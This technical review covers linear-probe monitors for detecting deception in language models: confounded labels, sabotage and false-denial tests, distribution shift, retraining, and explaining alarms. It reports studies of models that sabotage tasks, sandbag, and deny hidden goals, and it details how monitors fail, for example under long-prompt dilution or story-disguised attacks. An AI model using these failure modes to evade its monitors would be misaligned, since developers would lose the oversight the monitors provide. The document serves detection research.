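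Their probes read the activation at the last token. Accuracy was near chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% for models with more than 7 billion, and above 90% for versions trained to reason. To count directions, they trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger ones.

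The procedure removes filters, and a single pattern can support many of them, so its results do not imply that there are 100 kinds of deception. In the two-channel EEG example, a new classifier still worked well after the best filter was removed.

This effect could be large in a language model. Removing the filter's direction takes away only 6–21% of the squared length of the difference of means, at the angles Sadeghi and Becker found between the two. The next probe can use the rest, so the number of usable directions depends on the background as well as on deception.

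Differences of means can't be counted in this way, because two groups have only one. Removing it makes the two groups' averages equal, and a least-squares probe can then do no better than a constant guess, whether the deceptive group contains one kind of lie or twenty.

One label could still cover several kinds of deception, and a detector could catch all of them even if they share no single pattern. Suppose one kind raises the first entry of the activation by 1, another raises the second entry by 1, and the two are equally common. With weights of (1, 1), a detector's score rises by 1 for either kind. But the difference between the mean deceptive and mean honest activations is (0.5, 0.5), which doesn't match the change that either kind produces.

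In general, if kind k makes up a share pₖ of the deceptive examples and has the pattern aₖ, the difference of means is

δ = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + p_K a_K

This average depends on the mix of examples the developer collected. If two patterns have equal length and equal shares of the examples, and the cosine between them is ρ, the cosine between their average and each pattern is √((1 + ρ)/2). For K perpendicular patterns, again with equal lengths and shares, that cosine is 1/√K, or 0.25 for 16 patterns.

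In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) computed separate differences of means for instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B to find out whether the two differ. In the instructed data, the labels recorded whether the model was instructed to deceive. In the spontaneous data, the prompt gave the model only an incentive to deceive, and a second language model judged whether the answer was deceptive.

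With activations averaged over the response, the difference-of-means directions for the two settings had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. If the two fabrication directions have equal length, their average has a cosine of 0.87 with each. That would make the average a reasonable summary, though it would hide real differences. The cosines rose when Luikham removed the direction that separated the two settings, so some of the mismatch came from the settings rather than the deception.

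The patterns also depended on when Luikham measured them. At the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, the cosines between the patterns from the two settings were only 0.05 and 0.01. A probe at that token barely predicted spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.60), although steering worked best with differences of means from that same token. Probes on the response had an AUROC of 0.98, but they may detect that the model is deceiving without detecting what led it to do so.

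Natarajan and colleagues' probes also suggest that some differently named types of deception share a pattern. Their 16 probes fell into four groups based on how similarly they scored the test examples. The probe for counterfeiting formed a group of its own, while six others, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave very similar scores.

### A pattern inherits the confounds in its labels

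A confound is anything other than deception that differs between the deceptive and honest examples. If c measures the confound and b is its pattern, the model of the measurements becomes

x = a·s + b·c + n

With accurate labels, the difference of means is

δ = a + b·Δ

where Δ is the average value of c in the deceptive examples minus its average in the honest ones. Switching from the filter to the pattern doesn't remove b·Δ, because it doesn't change which examples the developer compared.

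The switch can even make things worse. Suppose deception raises the first entry of the activation by 1, fiction raises the second entry by 1, and each entry has independent noise with a variance of 0.1. The table shows what happens when fiction is more common among the deceptive examples. Each filter is scaled so that its first entry is 1.

| Fiction among deceptive examples | Fiction among honest examples | Difference of means | Filter |
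|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 70% | 30% | (1, 0.4) | (1, 0.13) |
| 90% | 10% | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0.42) |
| 100% | 0% | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

In the third row, a developer who read the difference of means as a description of deception would think the second entry was nearly as important as the first. The filter relies less on fiction because each group contains both fiction and fact, so fiction adds to the variance within the groups, which the filter discounts as background. In the last row, fiction and deception always occur together, so neither calculation can tell them apart.

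A developer who knows which examples are fiction can correct for the confound by computing the difference of means separately for fiction and for fact, then averaging the two. In the third row, this gives the correct pattern (1, 0). It is impossible in the last row, where the developer would have to collect honest fiction and factual lies. Either way, the developer must first notice the confound.

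Wrong labels have a different effect. If a share e₁ of the "deceptive" labels and a share e₀ of the "honest" labels are wrong, and the errors are random, the difference of means becomes

(1 − e₁ − e₀)·a

Random labeling errors shrink the difference between the mean activations for lies and honest answers, but they don't change its direction. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the labels in one dataset, in which models answer questions about dangerous topics under pressure. The checker disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. If every disagreement were a random labeling error, the difference of means would be 53% as long as it would be with correct labels. But errors are rarely random. If most of them occur on difficult questions, the difference of means will also reflect difficulty.

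In *AgentDecept*, the probe that reached an AUROC of 0.979 for falsification used transcripts from Gemini agents but activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, which had only processed the transcripts. GLM had not falsified anything, so the labels did not describe its own behavior. GLM may have represented the agent's turns as its own, but the probe could also have been detecting text in which someone deceives. A monitor that detects such text might still be useful to an operator, but it would tell an investigator little about how GLM itself deceives.

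### Sabotage and false denials

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to remove such confounds from their training data. About three-quarters of their transcripts come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added. For example, they take a truthful or deceptive answer from MASK, add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and make the model reply "Yes" or "No". Either reply can be a lie, depending on the earlier answer, so a monitor cannot infer the label from the word alone.

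They also used equal numbers of honest and deceptive transcripts and controlled for length and number of messages. Where a model had written its own lies, they added transcripts it had not written, so a probe could not use authorship as a shortcut. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. The main weakness is that most of the situations are artificial.

The main test was sabotage by AI agents. In 14 scenarios from the SHADE-Arena test suite, an agent had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden task that the user had not requested. After each action, Hollinsworth and colleagues inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They ran the model with both possible answers and compared the probe's two scores. If the agent has committed sabotage, "No" is false, so the question gives the probe a falsehood to detect.

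For a linear probe, we can see why the comparison helps. If the agent has sabotaged the task, "No" is false and "Yes" is true, so the score for "No" minus the score for "Yes" is

(w·a + w·n) − w·n = w·a

If the agent has behaved, "Yes" is the false answer and the difference is −w·a. Any background shared by both answers cancels, and the gap between saboteurs and honest agents doubles from w·a to 2w·a. The words "Yes" and "No" also affect the score, but if that effect doesn't depend on the context, it shifts every comparison by the same amount.

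The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on a second suite, BashArena. The strongest text monitors that saw only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was much larger at a false positive rate of 1%, where one probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a text monitor did. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same data they used to measure recall, so recall in deployment could be lower.

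The positive label here covers every step from the first one that pursues the hidden task onward. The experimenters requested that task, so the result shows that probes can detect instructed sabotage and false denials of it. We can't conclude from this alone that probes would detect an agent that sabotaged its work for its own reasons.

The strongest probes were more complex than simple linear ones. One was a small transformer that combined activations from six layers and many tokens, and another used the covariance of activations across tokens. These probes do not have a single weight vector, so Haufe and colleagues' formula does not apply to them directly. Using them for detection makes it even more necessary to get a description from another source.

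Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that the text does not reveal. They used models that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other. With their written reasoning removed, a probe separated the two models with an AUROC of 0.995.

Performance varied more across all eight models with hidden goals. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of them, just over 0.80 for two, and only 0.63 for the last, which deliberately gave wrong answers to math questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model did not believe it had the goal unless the conversation reminded it, and AUROC rose to 0.93 when they included an example of the behavior. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes such a probe hard to prove wrong, because researchers can attribute any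 miss to a missing belief.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probability that a model would admit to lying with the probability that it would deny lying. This comparison worked about as well as a probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 versus 0.908 for the probe. Most of the information was therefore available in the models' next-token probabilities, even though the models denied their goals when asked.

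The eighth model was trained to promote a fictional cloud company to enterprise customers but not to free users. When the system prompt described an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a false positive rate of 2%. When it described a free user, the probe caught only 2%, so a developer who tested only that context would have missed almost all of the false denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to a free user.

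### Objections to the labels

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, so they can't test whether a detector works on such deception. People often infer what an animal believes from its actions and its likely goals, such as finding food or escaping danger. A language model's goals are uncertain, and in an ordinary conversation its only actions are statements, so it is difficult to tell which of two contradictory statements the model believes.

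One way to avoid judging intent is to detect only statements a model knows to be false, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do. Smith and colleagues think this may be promising, but that reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs remain a problem because the monitor's target still depends on what the model believes. A detector of falsehoods could also miss deception that relies on carefully chosen truths. The research group EleutherAI noted a related limitation in a lie-detection contest, where a judge could often identify the lies by checking facts, without understanding anyone's goals.

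Cooney and colleagues looked for beliefs in models' written reasoning. They trained 13 models that reason openly about a hidden behavior but deny it in their answers. Some, for example, believe that the user is a woman. Such a model may use feminine forms when translating a sentence into French, yet deny knowing the user's gender. The later of the two Qwen versions trained this way acted on the belief in 78% of new situations, which makes it less likely that the behavior is a simple reflex.

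On these models, a probe built with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUROC was 0.75, so it ranked the answers better than its threshold classified them. Seven of the eight models in Hollinsworth and colleagues' hidden-goal test came from this set, and the probes in that test did much better on most of them. The poor result therefore reflects the older probe and its training data more than a limit of activation monitoring.

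Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this approach limits the tests to lies that researchers can detect in some other way, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. A language model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Smith and colleagues add that if reasoning is the only source of labels, researchers will label as honest any deception that a model does not write down.

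Another way to establish what a model believes is to ask it the same question with and without pressure to lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, did this in 12 settings and then had a language model review the labels. The review changed about 25% of the labels overall, and 46% in a setting that tested whether models judge a message differently when they believe they wrote it. Many of the apparent lies in that setting could have been random changes of answer. The detectors, which were fine-tuned language models rather than probes, did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training.

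Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker hope is that a detector will help uncover bad behavior, even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying. The stronger is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes. Imperfect labels do less damage to the weaker hope, because an operator can check whether alarms lead to real problems. An investigator who wants to know what deception looks like inside the model needs labels that mark deception itself.

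Even perfectly labeled examples of deception might not share an internal pattern. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a standard tactic in chess. A program that searches through possible moves may use the tactic often, and an opponent can learn to expect it, but the program need not contain any representation of the tactic because each use can result from the search alone. Deception in a language model could likewise be a regularity in its behavior with no common internal cause. A probe might then work on the examples it was trained on and fail on others.

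## What happens to a monitor when the data or the model changes

A developer fits a monitor on existing transcripts and then runs it on new conversations. Researchers call the difference between these two datasets distribution shift. The language model can also change when its developer trains it further. Either change can harm the monitor. It may still rank lies above honest answers but have the wrong threshold for flagging them, or it may start ranking lies lowest.

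### Four kinds of change

To separate the possibilities, we can write the average background explicitly:

x = m + a·s + n

Here m is the background mean and n is the scatter around it, with covariance R. A linear probe's scores average w·m for honest answers and w·m + w·a for deceptive ones. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of σ = √(wᵀRw). If the scores are bell-shaped and the alarm threshold is t, then

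false positive rate = Φ((w·m − t)/σ)

recall = Φ((w·m + w·a − t)/σ)

AUROC = Φ(w·a/(σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use the AUROC formula to analyze how a probe fitted on one dataset performs on another. The table shows what happens if the probe's weights and threshold stay fixed.

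| What changes | Term affected | AUROC | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background covariance | σ | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Background mean | w·m | Stays the same | Changes | Changes |
| Pattern | w·a | Changes | Stays the same | Changes |
| The model's own weights | Any of these | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Further training changes the model's own weights, so the same transcript produces different activations, and m, a and R can all change at once.

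A developer who checks only the AUROC will miss a change in the background mean, even if the monitor has started flagging many more harmless cases. Resetting the threshold to give the desired false positive rate corrects this and requires only harmless examples. An AUROC below 0.5 points to the pattern as the cause, because σ is always positive and only w·a can be negative. In these formulas, the pattern is the full difference between the class means in the new data, including any confounds.

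In the two-channel EEG example, the conditions had averages of (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), and the best filter was (1, 2). If the second condition stands for deception and the threshold is midway between the averages, at a score of zero, the filter flags 1.0% of honest cases. Channel 1 alone, which is the difference-of-means direction, flags 6.9%.

If the correlation between the channels reverses sign, adding twice channel 2 increases the background in channel 1 instead of cancelling it. The variance of the filter's score rises from 0.42 to 2.82, and its false positive rate rises to 18.6%. Channel 1 alone still has a false positive rate of 6.9%, because its variance has not changed.

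Now suppose the correlation stays the same but a new source of noise adds (2, −1)z to the recordings, where z has variance 0.5. The filter's score changes by 2z − 2z = 0, so it still flags 1.0%. Channel 1's variance rises from 1.02 to 3.02, and its false positive rate rises to about 19%. Neither choice is always more robust, because they are sensitive to noise in different directions.

A shift in the background mean can also favor either monitor. If channel 2 rises by 0.5 in every recording, the filter's scores rise by 1 and it flags 22% of honest cases, while channel 1 alone is unaffected. If channel 1 rises by 1 and channel 2 falls by 0.5, the filter is unaffected, but channel 1 alone flags 31% of honest cases.

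When the pattern changes, the effect on the filter depends more on the direction of the change than on its size. If the pattern changes from (3, 0) to (2, −1), it rotates by 27 degrees, but w·a becomes zero and the filter can no longer detect the state. If it changes to (1, 1) instead, it rotates by 45 degrees, but w·a is still 3 and the filter works as well as before.

Measurements on language models support the AUROC formula. Ying and colleagues compared probes fitted on one dataset with probes fitted on another, and found that the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data predicts the old probe's AUROC there. A straight line accounted for at least 93% of the variance in every set of tests, which covered three models and datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. When they used the ordinary cosine between the probes' weight vectors instead, the figure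 fell as low as 6%. Their method needs labels for the new data, so a developer can't use it to predict how a probe will perform on unlabeled data.

### Filters and differences of means on new data

Bhandari and colleagues (2026) compared the Fisher discriminant with the difference of means in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They asked three small models trivia questions, appended "True" or "False" to each answer, and trained probes to detect whether the appended word was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer nor the word alone revealed the label. They then tested the probes on two other sets of questions without refitting them.

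| Model | New questions | AUROC, Fisher discriminant | AUROC, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | HaluEval | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2b | PopQA | 0.56 | Not significantly above chance |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HaluEval | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HaluEval | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The Fisher discriminant did better in four of the six tests. In Qwen, the difference of means did better on both new sets, although its AUROC on held-out questions of the original kind was only 0.54, compared with 0.70 for the Fisher discriminant. The PopQA labels may be partly responsible. The questions are about obscure subjects, so the models often asked for clarification, and the automatic scoring marked those replies as wrong. In the other two models, the comparison also can't separate the effect of the direction from that of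 the layer, because Bhandari and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each probe.

The evidence on deception comes from *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026). They trained probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B using 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested the probes on four kinds of lie from the Liars' Bench benchmark, at layers one-fifth and two-thirds of the way through the model. The table gives the AUROC of a logistic probe and of the difference of means.

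| Kind of lie | Logistic, one-fifth | Difference of means, one-fifth | Logistic, two-thirds | Difference of means, two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Wrong answers on dangerous topics | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

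The logistic probe had the higher AUROC in all four tests where either probe beat chance, which again slightly favors the filter. But the kind of lie made far more difference than the choice of probe. At the deeper layer, the logistic probe's AUROC ranged from 0.13 to 0.84 across the kinds of lie. With the same threshold, it caught 99% of the model's false claims about itself and none of the model's denials of hazardous knowledge.

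The activations did contain the missing information. When Moustafa and colleagues fitted a new probe to each kind of lie, the new probes reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 1.00. These probes read the model's response to a follow-up question instead of its original answer, so their scores are not an exact upper limit for the other probes.

The most informative failure is on denials of hazardous knowledge. Under the bell-curve formula, an AUROC of 0.13 means that lies scored 1.6 standard deviations below honest answers on average. The difference between lies and honest answers must have pointed the opposite way along the probe's weights, because neither added noise nor a shift that affects both classes equally could produce this result. Moustafa and colleagues attribute it to safety-driven denials having the reverse of the representation found in plain fabrications, and to the gap between their synthetic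 training data and the benchmark. A confound could also produce it. For example, a false denial of dangerous knowledge may sound like an honest assistant's cautious replies.

Research on true and false statements offers a simpler case of a reversed pattern. Earlier researchers found that probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany", often fail on negated ones. *Truth is universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains this failure by showing that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace instead of along one line.

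A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose truth changes the activation by g + h in affirmative statements and by g − h in negated ones. A difference of means from affirmative statements alone points along g + h. On negated statements, the difference between its average scores for true and false is

(g + h)·(g − h) = |g|² − |h|²

which is negative if h is longer than g. The probe would then rank false statements above true ones. If the training set contains equal numbers of both kinds, h cancels out of the difference of means. The resulting probe works on both kinds as long as g and h are perpendicular.

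### Fixed thresholds on new kinds of text

A threshold for a probe that detects harmful requests can carry over very badly to new text, even text as ordinary as a short question. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained such probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe requests deliberately contain alarming words. A safe prompt might ask how to kill a computer process. He then tested the probes on OR-Bench, which includes 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful.

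At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of these harmless prompts, compared with 0–3% of everyday instructions. They caught 59–81% of the harmful prompts. The probes were partly detecting whether a request sounded harmful, even though Tsatsos trained them on data designed to prevent this. For a deception monitor, the equivalent of these harmless prompts would be honest text about fraud or secrecy.

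Tsatsos also set the threshold to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest. At that threshold, the probes caught only 19–34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench, because they gave those prompts lower scores. An operator may therefore learn little about recall on one dataset from recall on another.

Length is another common change. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on cyberattack requests hidden in very long prompts, some with nearly a million tokens. The linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. If the harmful passage occupies k of n tokens, it raises the average score by only

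(k/n)·(w·a)

so 1,000 harmful tokens among 900,000 have about a thousandth of their full effect. This is a change in the pattern, since the averaged activation moves in the same direction but much less far.

Taking a maximum avoids the dilution but creates false alarms, because a long text offers more chances for a high score. When Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with the highest value of a moving average, the linear probe missed only 1.7% of the long attacks but flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

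A better solution was a probe that learns how much weight to give each token and takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. After training on short prompts alone, it missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, but it still missed 42% of attacks disguised as stories. None of the detectors that Kramár and colleagues tested, including prompted language models, was best on every kind of shift.

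### Using descriptions to choose what a probe reads

Describing a monitor's activations can help to prevent its failures as well as explain them afterwards. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) follows Kirch and colleagues in attributing poor transfer to correlations that exist only in the training dataset. If developers could recognize which parts of the activation carry these correlations, they could stop the probe from using those parts.

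In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios in which the model could lie. The test sets, which included reports on insider trading and deliberate underperformance, came from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, which introduced Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe. An ordinary probe reached an AUROC of 0.706 on the trading reports and 0.606 on the underperformance.

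They computed the top 100 principal components of the training activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They then used labels from each test set to search for the few components that worked best on it, but still fitted the probe's weights on the role-playing data alone. With about 15 components, the AUROC reached 0.929 on the trading reports and 0.832 on the underperformance. A transferable probe therefore existed, but a developer who had the labels needed to find it could simply train on them.

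To choose components without such labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the eight training examples that scored highest on each component and the eight that scored lowest. The model described the contrast between the two groups and rated how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. For example, it gave a high rating to a contrast between deflecting a question and providing details, and a low one to a contrast between talk of medical leave and talk of projects. They kept the 19 components that twice received the highest rating given to any component.

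| Test | All activations | 19 components chosen by description | Best components found with test labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

The 19 components also did better than the 19 with the most variance and the remaining 81. This is the strongest evidence that explanation can improve detection, and it complicates the conclusion that developers should obtain a description separately from the weights. But the descriptions only determined which components the probe could use. An optimizer then chose the weights to separate the training labels, and no description of deception served as the detector.

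The result has narrow support because it comes from one model and a training set with only 59 honest examples. The descriptions were also fallible, since the label-based search included the low-rated contrast about medical leave among its selected components for both tests. Yoo and Skapars did not remove any components from the running model, so the descriptions show what accompanies each component but may not show what the model uses it for.

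Mahadik and Skapars chose the directions in advance. They asked Llama-3.2-3B to answer questions as various characters, including honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker, and deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator. They averaged the activations for each character and used the main directions in which the characters differed. Probes that used only three of these directions transferred better between most pairs of deception datasets than probes that used the whole activation, but did worse in some cases where the training and test data came from the same dataset. Directions based on characters could also cause more false alarms on role-play.

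### When the model changes

Developers often train chat and reasoning models from an existing base model. Tsatsos tested whether a probe for harmful requests still works after this further training, using four base models and two successors of each. One successor was trained to follow instructions, and the other was trained on a stronger model's written reasoning (distillation).

The difference between the mean activations for unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If each class were spread equally in all directions and rotation by an angle θ were the only change, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes, or 82–86% for the distilled models. The old probes kept 88–98%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probes did not use, as in the two-channel example,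 where the pattern rotated by 45 degrees without harming the filter.

The thresholds transferred less well. In the distilled models, the old probes flagged 38–68% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, up from 29–42% in the base models. The AUROC on the same benchmark changed by no more than 0.042, so a developer who judged the transfer by AUROC would have missed most of this increase in false alarms.

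Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a developer can still monitor a model after training it. Each level lets the developer change more of the original monitor than the one before.

| Level | What the developer does | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reuses the original linear probe | Direction, type of probe, layer and model |
| 2 | Refits a linear probe | Type of probe, layer and model |
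| 3 | Fits a nonlinear probe | Layer and model |
| 4 | Reads a different layer | Model |
| 5 | Has a separate model read the input or output | Nothing |

If a monitor fails at level 1 but works at level 2, the information is still linearly available at the same layer, and refitting restores the monitor. If it works only at level 5, the text may reveal the behavior, but there is no evidence that anyone can still detect the behavior from the monitored model's activations.

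Fel and colleagues used internal directions to train models away from unwanted behavior, then tested both the original monitors and refitted ones. This is a harder test for a monitor than ordinary training. In a model trained not to become sycophantic (excessively agreeable), the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe had a perfect score. In models trained not to open a forbidden file, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to between 0.57 and 0.90, depending on the training method. Refitting restored it to at least 0.97.

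The results for harmful answers were similar. With one training method, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.58–0.64 within 50 updates, and refitting raised it to 0.84–0.86. After 400 updates, the original probe's AUROC in one model was only 0.30, but refitted linear probes reached at least 0.83. Nonlinear probes improved on the linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04. With a gentler training method, the difference of means in one model rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84.

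Refitting a linear probe does not always restore detection. After LEACE removed linear information about the background from one layer of Fel and colleagues' image model, linear probes barely detected the background, but a nonlinear probe still detected it with an AUROC above 0.98. LEACE had made the two background groups' averages equal, but their covariances still differed. A model might also learn to evade its monitor deliberately, and the monitor's success after other kinds of training does not rule that out.

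Training can also change how different kinds of dishonesty relate to each other. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), by Ying, Ravfogel, Kriegeskorte and Hase, reports that training a text predictor to be an assistant moved its directions for sycophancy away from those for other kinds of truthfulness. As a result, probes trained on factual truth failed to detect sycophancy. Refitting such a probe on factual statements alone would not fix this failure.

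### Comparing the remedies

Diagonal loading is the easiest remedy to apply, since it needs no new data. In the two-channel example, a loading of 0.15 changes the filter from (1, 2) to (1, 1). The table shows false positive rates with the threshold still at zero.

| Weights | Original background | Correlation reversed | Noise added along (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, (1, 2) | 1.0% | 18.6% | 1.0% |
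| Loaded filter, (1, 1) | 2.3% | 13.0% | 7.4% |
| Channel 1 alone, (1, 0) | 6.9% | 6.9% | 19.4% |

The loaded filter is never the best of the three, but its worst-case false positive rate is the lowest, so it is a reasonable choice for a developer who can't predict how the background will change.

Real probes may benefit less. Bhandari and colleagues had at least 280 training examples for every entry of the activation, and loading their covariance made almost no difference to performance. Loading was essential for Sadeghi and Becker, who had fewer examples than entries. So it mainly protects against a poor estimate of the covariance, and it can't tell a lasting sign of deception from a quirk of the dataset. If the components of the activation are uncorrelated within each class, the loaded weight on component k is

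δₖ/(rₖ + μ)

where δₖ is the difference of means along that component and rₖ is the background variance. Loading therefore reduces the weights on low-variance components most. Many of the components that transferred in Yoo and Skapars's experiment had fairly low variance, so more loading would probably have made their probe worse.

Training on varied data can help the probe ignore irrelevant differences. Suppose half the training examples in each class come from a source that raises channel 2 by 0.5, and half from one that lowers it by 0.5. This adds 0.25 to the background variance of channel 2, and the best filter becomes (1, 0.75). If all the new recordings have channel 2 raised by 0.5, this filter flags 8% of honest cases instead of 22%, but when the average does not shift, it flags 3.2% instead of 1.0%.

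The evidence that varied training data helps is good but not uniform. Kramár and colleagues found that adding long prompts to the training data cut the share of long attacks that one probe missed from 88% to 1.3%, although training cost 22 times as much. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that training on all the kinds of truthfulness it tested still gives a general direction. But when Moustafa and colleagues compared training sets, the full mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best for any kind of test lie. Their mixture had only 1,000 examples, and if the types of lie had different patterns, the average of those patterns may have matched none of them well.

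Hollinsworth and colleagues' large, balanced dataset gave much better results on new situations, including sabotage by agents. On politically motivated falsehoods, their best kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for a combination of linear probes. Variety probably helps most when each kind of example has enough cases and balanced labels, and the probe is flexible enough to use more than one pattern.

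A developer can also refresh only the covariance, by recomputing R from recent activations and keeping the old difference of means. When the correlation reverses in the two-channel example, refreshing changes the filter to (1, −2) and returns the false positive rate to 1.0%. If only the noise along (2, −1) changes, the refreshed filter is still (1, 2). The recent activations can all come from honest examples if deceptive activations have the same covariance. If they include unlabeled deception and the old difference of means is slightly wrong, the refreshed filter may partly cancel the signal, as in a sensor array. The experiments on language models refitted whole probes, so the case for refreshing only the covariance rests mainly on the mathematics and on experience with sensor arrays.

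Refitting the whole probe can correct for all four kinds of change, but it requires labeled examples of deception from the new data. After a change to the model, the developer can run the old transcripts through the new version and keep their labels. This takes little work, but the new model's beliefs may differ from the old one's, so a label such as "knowing falsehood" may no longer be correct. If there are no labels for the new model, the developer can transfer the old probe with a map fitted on neutral text. Sadeghi and Becker found that a probe transferred this way kept most of its accuracy, even between unrelated models.

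A developer can first use recent harmless transcripts, which are easy to collect, to check whether the average score or its spread has changed, then reset the threshold and, if necessary, refresh the covariance. These transcripts can't be used to detect a change in the pattern, because the monitor then stops catching lies while the scores of honest answers stay the same. Only new examples of deception can show that change, so a developer needs to keep collecting them even when the false positive rate looks stable.

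## What could count as an explanation of an alarm

Suppose a language model is the sales assistant for a used-laptop shop. Its instructions include a request to clear old stock and an inspection note recording that one laptop's battery fails after an hour. A customer asks whether this laptop has any problems. The assistant replies that the laptop is in excellent condition and can ship tomorrow, and a deception monitor raises an alarm.

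An investigator who asks why the alarm went off could be asking about the monitor, the model's activations, the cause of the reply or the content of what the monitor detected. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not help answer another.

### Four questions about one alarm

| Question | Evidence in the laptop case | What could mislead the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs moved the score? | Rescoring the conversation after changing the inspection note, the sales request or parts of the reply | The monitor may use a phrase only to correct for the background |
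| How does the state show in the activations? | The average activation over many replies that hide a defect, minus the average over replies that disclose one | The two groups of replies may also differ in tone or product |
| What causes the behavior? | Changing the instructions, the activations or the training, and checking whether the assistant then discloses the fault | A strong intervention may change the reply by a route the model doesn't normally use |
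| What is the state about? | Comparing this case with ones where the assistant never saw the note, or where the customer already knows about the battery | The comparison cases may differ in some further way |

An alarm can have several correct explanations that seem to compete. The words "excellent condition" may have raised the score most, the request to clear old stock may have caused the omission, and the internal state that triggered the alarm may concern the battery. An investigator who heard only the first explanation might tell the developer to ban the phrase, and the assistant would then hide the fault using different words.

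Activation patching is one way to look for a cause inside the model. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) uses it to test whether models accurately explain their own answers. The investigator runs the conversation twice, once with the real inspection note and once with a note that reports a healthy battery, then copies the activation at one layer and token from one run into the other. The resulting change in the reply, if any, shows how much that activation matters to it.

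We can't answer any of the four questions from the monitor's weights alone. We also need the inputs to find out which of them moved the score, and the covariance to describe how the state shows in the activations. The weights can't show what caused the reply, because the monitor isn't part of the model, and the assistant would have hidden the fault without the monitor. They also can't show what the state is about, because a filter for sales talk and a filter for concealment are both just lists of numbers.

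A pattern shows only how the state appears in the activations. It is an average over many conversations, so this particular alarm could still be a false one caused by the background. The activations may also change along the pattern without affecting the reply, just as neurons can change their activity without playing a part in an animal's decision. Calling the pattern "concealment" relies on either the labels or the decoder's dictum that a system represents whatever one can decode from it.

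### Attribution and suppressor variables

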